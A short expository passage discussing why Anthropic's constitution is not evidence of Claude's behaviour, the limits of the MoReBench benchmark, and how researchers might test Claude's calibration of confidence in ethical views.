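The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, which is not evidence of how Claude behaves. MoReBench tested a Claude model released before this version of the constitution, and the benchmark's criteria assess the quality of reasoning, not confidence in ethical views. Calibration is also hard to test in ethics. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, but there is no agreed record of moral truths to compare with Claude's confidence. Researchers could test more modest requirements, such as whether Claude reports similar confidence in an ethical view when they reword the question,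 and whether its choices change when the stakes under that view rise.
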